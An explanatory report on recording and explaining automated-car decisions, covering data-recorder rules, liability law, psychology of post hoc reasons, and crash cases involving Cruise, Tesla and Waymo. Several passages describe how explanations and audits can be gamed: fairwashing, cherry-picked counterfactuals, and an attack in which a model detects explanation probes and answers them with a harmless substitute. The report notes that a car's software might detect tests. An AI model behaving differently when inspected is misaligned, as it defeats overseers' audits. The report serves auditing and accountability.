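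The data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD, is a separate recorder for the automated system. Under UN Regulation 157, it can show why the system switched off, for example because the driver took the wheel, but not why the system chose a path. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, TRL, a British transport research organisation, expects a DSSAD to help determine who was responsible for driving at the time of an incident and whether the system followed its fallback procedures.

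The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would require more data, but it is not yet binding. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had adopted the rules. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

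The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, describes a record of time-stamped events, such as the system switching on or leaving the conditions it can handle. It also describes a continuous record of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction proposed in April 2026, would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The working group on recorders has also approved a definition of "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Comparing what the software detected with what the camera showed would help investigators find perception errors. But these data do not include rejected options, attribute scores or weights.

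The working group left near misses to a second phase of its work, which was on the agenda for its meeting in Berlin on 6–8 October 2026. Until the rules cover near misses, a car could repeatedly pass cyclists too closely without having to keep a detailed record, unless it hit one.

Manufacturers will also have to explain their systems to approval authorities. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes an approach that relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests. A manufacturer could describe its goal function in the safety case, and an authority could ask about the weights. That would help the authority judge the design in advance, but it would not preserve the scores behind the overtake that injured the cyclist.

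EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and, in its preamble, leaves other automated vehicles to UN Regulation 157. Germany requires a longer list of data. Under section 1g of its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must store 13 kinds of data, including the software status, the weather and any alternative manoeuvres that a human supervisor approved. The duty covers near-accidents and unplanned swerves as well as crashes. People with a legal claim after a crash can demand the data they need from the keeper. They could learn that a supervisor had approved a manoeuvre, but not how the car had scored it.

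The UK's Act has no comparable list. It lets the government impose duties to collect and share information, makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. In 2025 the government was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027, so the detailed rules could still require records of options and weights.

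The United States is taking part in a parallel UN regulation under a different agreement. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, says each country must take such a regulation through its own national process. Companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA. In 2026, the agency asked to renew this requirement for three years in a reduced form that focuses on safety-critical information. A company may give a reason in its description of a crash, but it does not have to supply the scores behind that reason.

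### The right to explanation in the EU AI Act

The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act almost certainly does not extend to a cyclist hit by an automated car. Article 86, which grants the right, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists these systems by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and does not include driving a car. Article 2 also exempts products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 86.

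The Act can still affect vehicles indirectly. Wijbenga and colleagues explain that the EU must take it into account when adopting further rules on AI safety components under the vehicle regulations. The Act's record-keeping and transparency requirements for high-risk systems could therefore apply to cars through vehicle law. The right to explanation is in a different part of the Act, so legislators would have to add it separately.

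### When a manufacturer cannot produce a trace

Liability law could give manufacturers a stronger reason to keep traces than any of the recorder rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that come onto the market after that date, and the old rules will still apply to injuries caused by older cars.

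The cyclist would normally have to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that she could ask the court for access to relevant evidence the manufacturer has. She would first have to show that her claim was plausible, and the court would limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate. The court could also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the log contained thousands of paths.

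Courts will have to presume a defect in some cases, although the manufacturer can try to disprove it. Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists three:

- The defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the manufacturer had the log of the overtake and refused to hand it over, the court would presume that the car was defective. The manufacturer would then have to prove that it was not, probably without its best evidence.

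The outcome is less clear if the car never stored its options and weights. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so it would not apply to a log that was never made. On this reading, a manufacturer might be safer with no log than with a damaging one. The cyclist could argue that the missing log breaks a safety requirement, but only if some law required the log. Even then, the manufacturer could reply that recorders are meant to help investigators, not to prevent injuries.

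Another provision makes this strategy risky. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Without a log, she could more easily show that difficulty, and the manufacturer would have less evidence to rebut her claim. Courts have yet to settle how these provisions apply to automated cars, because the directive does not cover cars already on sale.

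A complete trace could also make the manufacturer lose the case. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The log would show that the car worked as its designers intended, and that they had accepted a 1-in-1,500 chance of a serious injury in exchange for one second. A court could then find the design itself defective.

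### Privacy, cost and secrecy

A log detailed enough to explain a car's choices also reveals where its passengers went and whom they passed. Wijbenga and colleagues warn that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may not fully address data from passengers and bystanders. Requiring camera images makes the privacy problem worse, because pedestrians cannot easily refuse to appear in them.

But a trace of the overtake needs the cyclist's distance, speed and predicted path, not her face. A car could encrypt its images and delete them after a few minutes unless something triggered the recorder. Regulators can also control access. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make DSSAD data retrievable through a publicly available standard but restrict access to some time stamps to protect personal data.

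Deleting everything else would remove the records of ordinary driving that investigators need to check a car's risk estimates and to find out whether it regularly shifts risk onto some road users. Manufacturers could keep a random sample of these records without images or exact locations, although even then a record might identify someone on an empty road.

How much storage a car needs depends on what it records. If a planner compares 1,000 paths ten times a second and scores each on six attributes, at four bytes per score, it would produce 240,000 bytes a second, or about 14 megabytes a minute. Eight cameras each taking 30 uncompressed two-megapixel images a second, at three bytes per pixel, would produce about 1.4 gigabytes a second, 6,000 times as much.

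The scores therefore take up too little space for storage to be a good reason not to record them. Storage is a stronger objection to keeping everything engineers would need to replay the perception software, including the images. Compressing the images would save space, but the network might respond differently to a compressed image than to the original.

Manufacturers have resisted recording requirements much smaller than those a trace would need. When the UN working group considered whether event data recorders should take two or ten samples a second, industry representatives objected to the burden of the higher rate, while regulators wanted it for reconstructing accidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the March 2026 meeting, the group adopted the higher rate of ten.

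Manufacturers could also argue that the logs would reveal trade secrets. This is a weak reason to withhold goal function weights that they have already published, but a perception network may have cost a great deal to train, and competitors could learn from it. The product liability directive requires courts to consider trade secrets and allows them to keep such evidence confidential. A court could appoint an expert to run the network on the manufacturer's premises without taking a copy. Regulators could also require manufacturers to deposit each software version with an approval authority before release, so that the version that was driving would still exist after the next update.

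## Whether an account given afterwards can be trusted

After a crash, the manufacturer usually turns the records into an account of the car's choice, and it may have a motive to deceive because it may owe damages. But an account can also be wrong when nobody intends to deceive, as psychologists have found by asking people about their own choices.

### Sincere reasons that were not causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent of shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a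 choice, much as an outsider would. In several of their studies, people who had only heard about the situation guessed the same reasons that participants gave.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Many defended a choice they had not made, and one praised a woman's earrings although the woman he had originally chosen wore none. Hall's team later reversed people's answers to a survey about moral principles. Most participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it.

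These experiments do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that people can report fairly accurately what they were paying attention to, especially at the time. For example, a shopper who compared two prices can report having done so. But a true report and an invented one may feel the same to the person giving them.

Similarly, an engineer who watches a video of a swerve, and knows that the car is supposed to protect pedestrians, may sincerely but wrongly say that it swerved to protect one. Driving models that write out their reasons can also give plausible reasons that had little effect on the car's path. Sincerity and fluency are therefore poor evidence that an account gives the real reasons for what the car did.

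The stocking experiment showed that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order, because nobody could erase a shopper's memory and ask again. With a car, an engineer can restore the original inputs, change the order in which the planner lists its options, and see whether that particular choice changes. This requires the car's records and the right software version, and the manufacturer usually holds both.

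### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial situations. Engineers debugging their own system want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant cannot use against it. A manufacturer and the person its car has injured are in much the same position as the bank and the applicant.

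One argument against trusting such accounts concerns post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model has made its decision. A victim can use an explanation to contest a decision only if the explanation is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so every explanation method has to make assumptions. SHAP, for example, compares the case with a reference group that somebody has to choose. The company can choose the method, its settings, the reference group and often the model itself. It can therefore select a convenient explanation without saying anything that an outsider could prove false.

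Bordt and colleagues show how many different explanations these choices allow. On one medical data set, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On a standard set of credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, all of the form "you would have got the loan if this had been different". An outsider who can query the model could check whether an explanation fits it. Bordt and colleagues point out that this outsider could also ignore the explanation and test the model's decisions directly.

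A company could also search for a flattering explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that this is possible. They trained a model on US census data to predict who had a high income. Its rate of favourable predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. They then wrote a program to search for short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. For each woman the model had rejected, the program could also find a list that rejected her but treated men and women in similar circumstances equally.

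The manufacturer of a learned driving policy could search for a formula that reproduced most of the car's recorded manoeuvres while giving as much weight as possible to harm. Testing the formula on new scenes might not reveal that it was misleading. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading explanations made to match a model's decisions about one group of people can also match its decisions about other people, and even the decisions of other models.

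A more elaborate trick is to make the system behave differently during an inspection. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack by Slack and co-workers on LIME and SHAP, which probe a model with unusual inputs. The attack used a program that detected these inputs and passed them to a harmless substitute model. The explanations then looked fair, while the real model continued to discriminate. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

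### Tricks that remain when the weights are public

Bordt and colleagues expect simple, interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests. A published goal function does prevent some manipulation, because the manufacturer cannot choose among explanation methods if everyone agrees to explain a choice by subtracting one option's weighted scores from another's. The manufacturer can still mislead people in at least four ways.

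Whoever explains a decision afterwards can mislead by choosing what to compare it with. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a lender who tells a woman that she would have got a loan with a higher income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few facts as possible, and by that criterion it should have mentioned gender. But it could hide the deception by switching to another reasonable criterion after seeing the possible explanations. A car maker has the same freedom if it can decide after a crash whether to compare hard braking with gentle braking, which would have killed the pedestrian, or with a swerve that would have missed him.

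Checking a few cases may not reveal that a provider is departing from its stated criterion for choosing explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, marital status or family relationship. Its explanations for the first ten people all fit the stated criterion, but eight of the first 100 did not.

The manufacturer can also redefine an attribute. The car that clipped a cyclist had given the overtake a harm score of 0.70 on a scale from 1 for no risk to 0 for a 1% risk of serious injury, so the score meant a 0.3% risk. If the manufacturer later said that a score of 0 meant a 0.1% risk, the same 0.70 would mean a 0.03% risk. The overtake would look ten times safer, although no score or weight in the trace had changed.

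Changing the weights is almost as easy if nobody has a copy of the originals. The car would have overtaken with any weight on harm below about 0.71. A manufacturer that had used 0.30 could therefore claim 0.70, and anyone who repeated the calculation would still find that passing scored higher overall. Records of other choices could expose the lie. If the same car had overtaken when passing scored 0.40 on harm instead of 0.70, with the other scores the same, its weight on harm must have been below about 0.52.

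Finally, the manufacturer can choose to report only the term that decided the outcome. In the earlier choice between braking and swerving, it could truthfully say that the car braked because swerving was illegal, without mentioning that the formula also compared the victims' ages, which Germany's ethics commission would forbid.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

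Cruise's early public account described the other driver's collision and its own car's hard braking, but left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate Cruise's response, reported in January 2024 that the employees who met officials the day after the crash had known about the dragging. They played a video of the whole event without pointing it out, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after those meetings. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports to NHTSA. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

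An accurate trace of the car's braking would not have corrected this account. The car made at least two important choices, and Cruise described the one that reflected better on the company. A company that publishes its weights can therefore also mislead by choosing which moment to explain. An account of a crash should cover every choice from the approach until the vehicle finally comes to rest.

Outsiders could check from video and physical evidence that another car had hit the woman first and that the Cruise car had dragged her, but not why the Cruise car had pulled over. Exponent, an engineering firm that worked on the investigation, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. This explanation is easier to believe because it reflected poorly on Cruise, but it depended on Cruise's data.

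### The missing Tesla data

Benavides v. Tesla concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a phone he had dropped. His Tesla went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

The car had sent Tesla a package of crash data within minutes. When the plaintiffs requested the data, Tesla said it could not find it. The plaintiffs' experts then examined a copy of the car computer's memory and found a log of the upload, evidence that the data had reached Tesla. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately.

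At the trial in 2025, Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator and not watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger without warning him, and that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. The two explanations are compatible, and the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

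Once outsiders had the data, they could check the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and what the software had detected, but not whether the driver would have paid more attention if Tesla had marketed Autopilot differently. The claim that Tesla had no such data was the hardest to check, because the plaintiffs could not disprove it until the experts examined the car's computer.

### Waymo's modelled driver

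On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. EVMagz reported that the child had minor injuries.

Waymo also compared its car with a human driver. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes the company's claim that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that the difference demonstrates its system's "material safety benefit".

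The comparison suggests that the car reacted faster than a person would have. But if "the same situation" includes approaching at 17 mph, it leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would have been going more slowly. As a rough estimate, using figures that are not Waymo's, suppose the modelled driver takes 0.7 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². To hit the child at 14 mph, this driver must have been about 6.5 metres away when the child appeared, covering 5.3 metres while reacting and 1.2 metres while braking. A driver approaching at 12 mph, with the same reactions and brakes, would have stopped within 5.6 metres and missed the child. At that braking rate, the slower driver would have stopped in time as long as both drivers' reaction time was above about 0.3 seconds.

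Federal investigators are interested in how the car approached the scene as well as how it braked. NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation, noting that the crash happened within two blocks of the school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to EVMagz, the agency wants to assess whether the car was cautious enough for those conditions. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation and does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. KQED reported that California's motor vehicle department was working with NHTSA and the NTSB on the Santa Monica crash. The two federal agencies had also opened separate investigations of Waymo incidents in Austin, Texas.

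Outsiders could check the location and the conditions near the school. To check the two speeds, they would need the car's logs, which NHTSA can demand. The 14 mph figure is harder to verify. Peer reviewers can judge whether a model of human reactions is reasonable in general, but someone would have to rerun it with the positions and times from this crash to confirm the figure. Even then, investigators would need evidence of how fast attentive people drive past a school at drop-off time.

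### How explanations affect trust and blame

People tend to prefer explanations that give a car a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people animated driving scenes and asked them to describe or explain what a blue car did. Even when people were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38% of the answers contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to". Half of the participants had read that the car was self-driving, but this did not significantly change how much purpose their explanations contained.

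Another 382 people rated the explanations. They gave higher quality ratings to explanations that seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions more, and no other feature the researchers measured predicted those ratings as well. This feature also best predicted whether raters agreed that an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car. Their agreement depended little on whether the researchers had asked for an explanation in terms of goals, causes or alternatives. Longer explanations also received higher quality ratings.

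None of these ratings measured whether the explanations were faithful, because the writers had only seen the animation. Anyone with the records could check an explanation such as "waiting scored 0.84 and passing scored 0.76". A passenger would probably prefer "the car waited to keep the cyclist safe", but a manufacturer could say that about any wait, including one caused by a faulty sensor.

Explanations can also change people's beliefs about the principles a machine follows. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) gave 245 people a robot's judgement about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five. The robot explained its judgement by the number of lives saved, by the harm the action would cause, or by whether the action was bad in itself. Participants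 then predicted its judgement about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Those who read about the number of lives saved were much more likely to expect the robot to approve. Adding an explanation of the alternative action did not help significantly, perhaps because people could work it out for themselves.

A true explanation, even one short sentence, can help people anticipate what a machine will do. But the participants could not check the robot's reasoning, and they would presumably have drawn the same conclusions from a false explanation. A manufacturer could therefore give people a clear but mistaken idea of how its cars choose.

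Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues worry that explanations can also move blame away from designers (*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, 2022). People blame an agent partly for the reasons behind its actions, so a system that seems to give reasons may look like a suitable target for blame. It may also seem more capable and intentional than one without explanations. Saying that "the car decided to protect its passenger", rather than that "the company gave its customers priority", directs attention to the car and away from the people who made the decision and can pay damages and change the design.

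Explanations may also shift blame to the people affected. Someone who learns what would have changed a decision can appear to have had control over it, even if they could not have acted on the information. The Utrecht goal function carries this risk because it includes the victim's moral responsibility. A trace might list a contribution of 0.49 because a pedestrian was partly responsible for the danger. Readers could mistake this estimate, which the software made in a fraction of a second, for a finding of fault.

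Lima and colleagues base their argument on other researchers' experiments, including studies in which people blamed automated systems for harm whether or not the systems explained themselves. They do not claim that explanations alone create blame, and they did not test whether adding an explanation increases blame. Their concern also applies less to published weights than to post hoc explanations. They recommend interpretable systems because these draw attention to the designers' role. Somebody chose a weight of 0.6 on harm, so an account that names the company and the date of its decision would make it less convincing to blame the car instead.

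### Tests for a trustworthy account

A manufacturer should deposit its weights with an independent body before its cars use them. The deposit should include the definition and scale of every attribute and the rule for choosing which rejected option to compare. This would expose most changes made after a crash. Hinns and colleagues likewise think that fixed and reproducible procedures are a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking later. A company that wanted to keep its formula secret could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Regulators would have to process a new deposit whenever a software update changed the formula. However, a deposit proves only that the weights existed, and doesn't show that the car used them. A company could deposit several versions and pick one after a crash, unless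 the car's log recorded which version it was running.

An independent examiner should then recompute the choice. The totals take only a few minutes to check, but rerunning the software to check the scores could be expensive, and an injured person could rarely afford it without help from a court or an insurer. Recomputation would catch wrong totals and scores that the software did not produce, but not a perception error that the software repeats in every replay, such as the one in Tempe. The examiner should also receive a random sample of ordinary choices, because a company that selects the records can leave out the ones that contradict its account.

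The car should also have to pass counterfactual tests, and the examiner, not the manufacturer, should choose the changes to each scene. This requires a good simulator and many scenes. If the software departed from its formula in 1% of scenes, a test of 100 randomly chosen scenes would have a 37% chance of missing every departure, and a test of 300 would have a 5% chance. The main weakness is that the software, or the people running it, might detect the test.

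Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a partial solution. The company has to answer a large set of questions without knowing which of them the auditor will use, and the auditor retrieves the chosen answers with a cryptographic method that hides the selection. If 200 answers out of 10,000 will count, a company that wants to falsify 20 of those would have to falsify about 1,000 in total. It could still do so, but an auditor would be more likely to notice. Godinot and colleagues designed the method for models that classify cases, so adapting it to cars would mean simulating thousands of scenes that nobody would examine.

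The manufacturer should disclose every option the planner compared at each relevant moment, including all the scores and the margin by which each rejected option lost. This would prevent the manufacturer from choosing a flattering comparison or reporting only the term that decided the choice. However, a victim would need software or an expert to make sense of thousands of paths, and competitors might learn how the planner works. Disclosure also cannot reveal a safer path that the planner never generated.

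Even a complete list of options can mislead if many of them are nearly the same. If a planner samples 1,000 paths, the second-best path might be the chosen one moved one centimetre to the left, and comparing the two would not explain why the car did not stop. The account would need to group the paths into manoeuvres, such as braking, swerving and holding speed, and compare the best path in each group. A manufacturer could also manipulate the groups, for instance by putting a gentle swerve and a dangerous one together, so it should have to file the grouping rule along with the weights.
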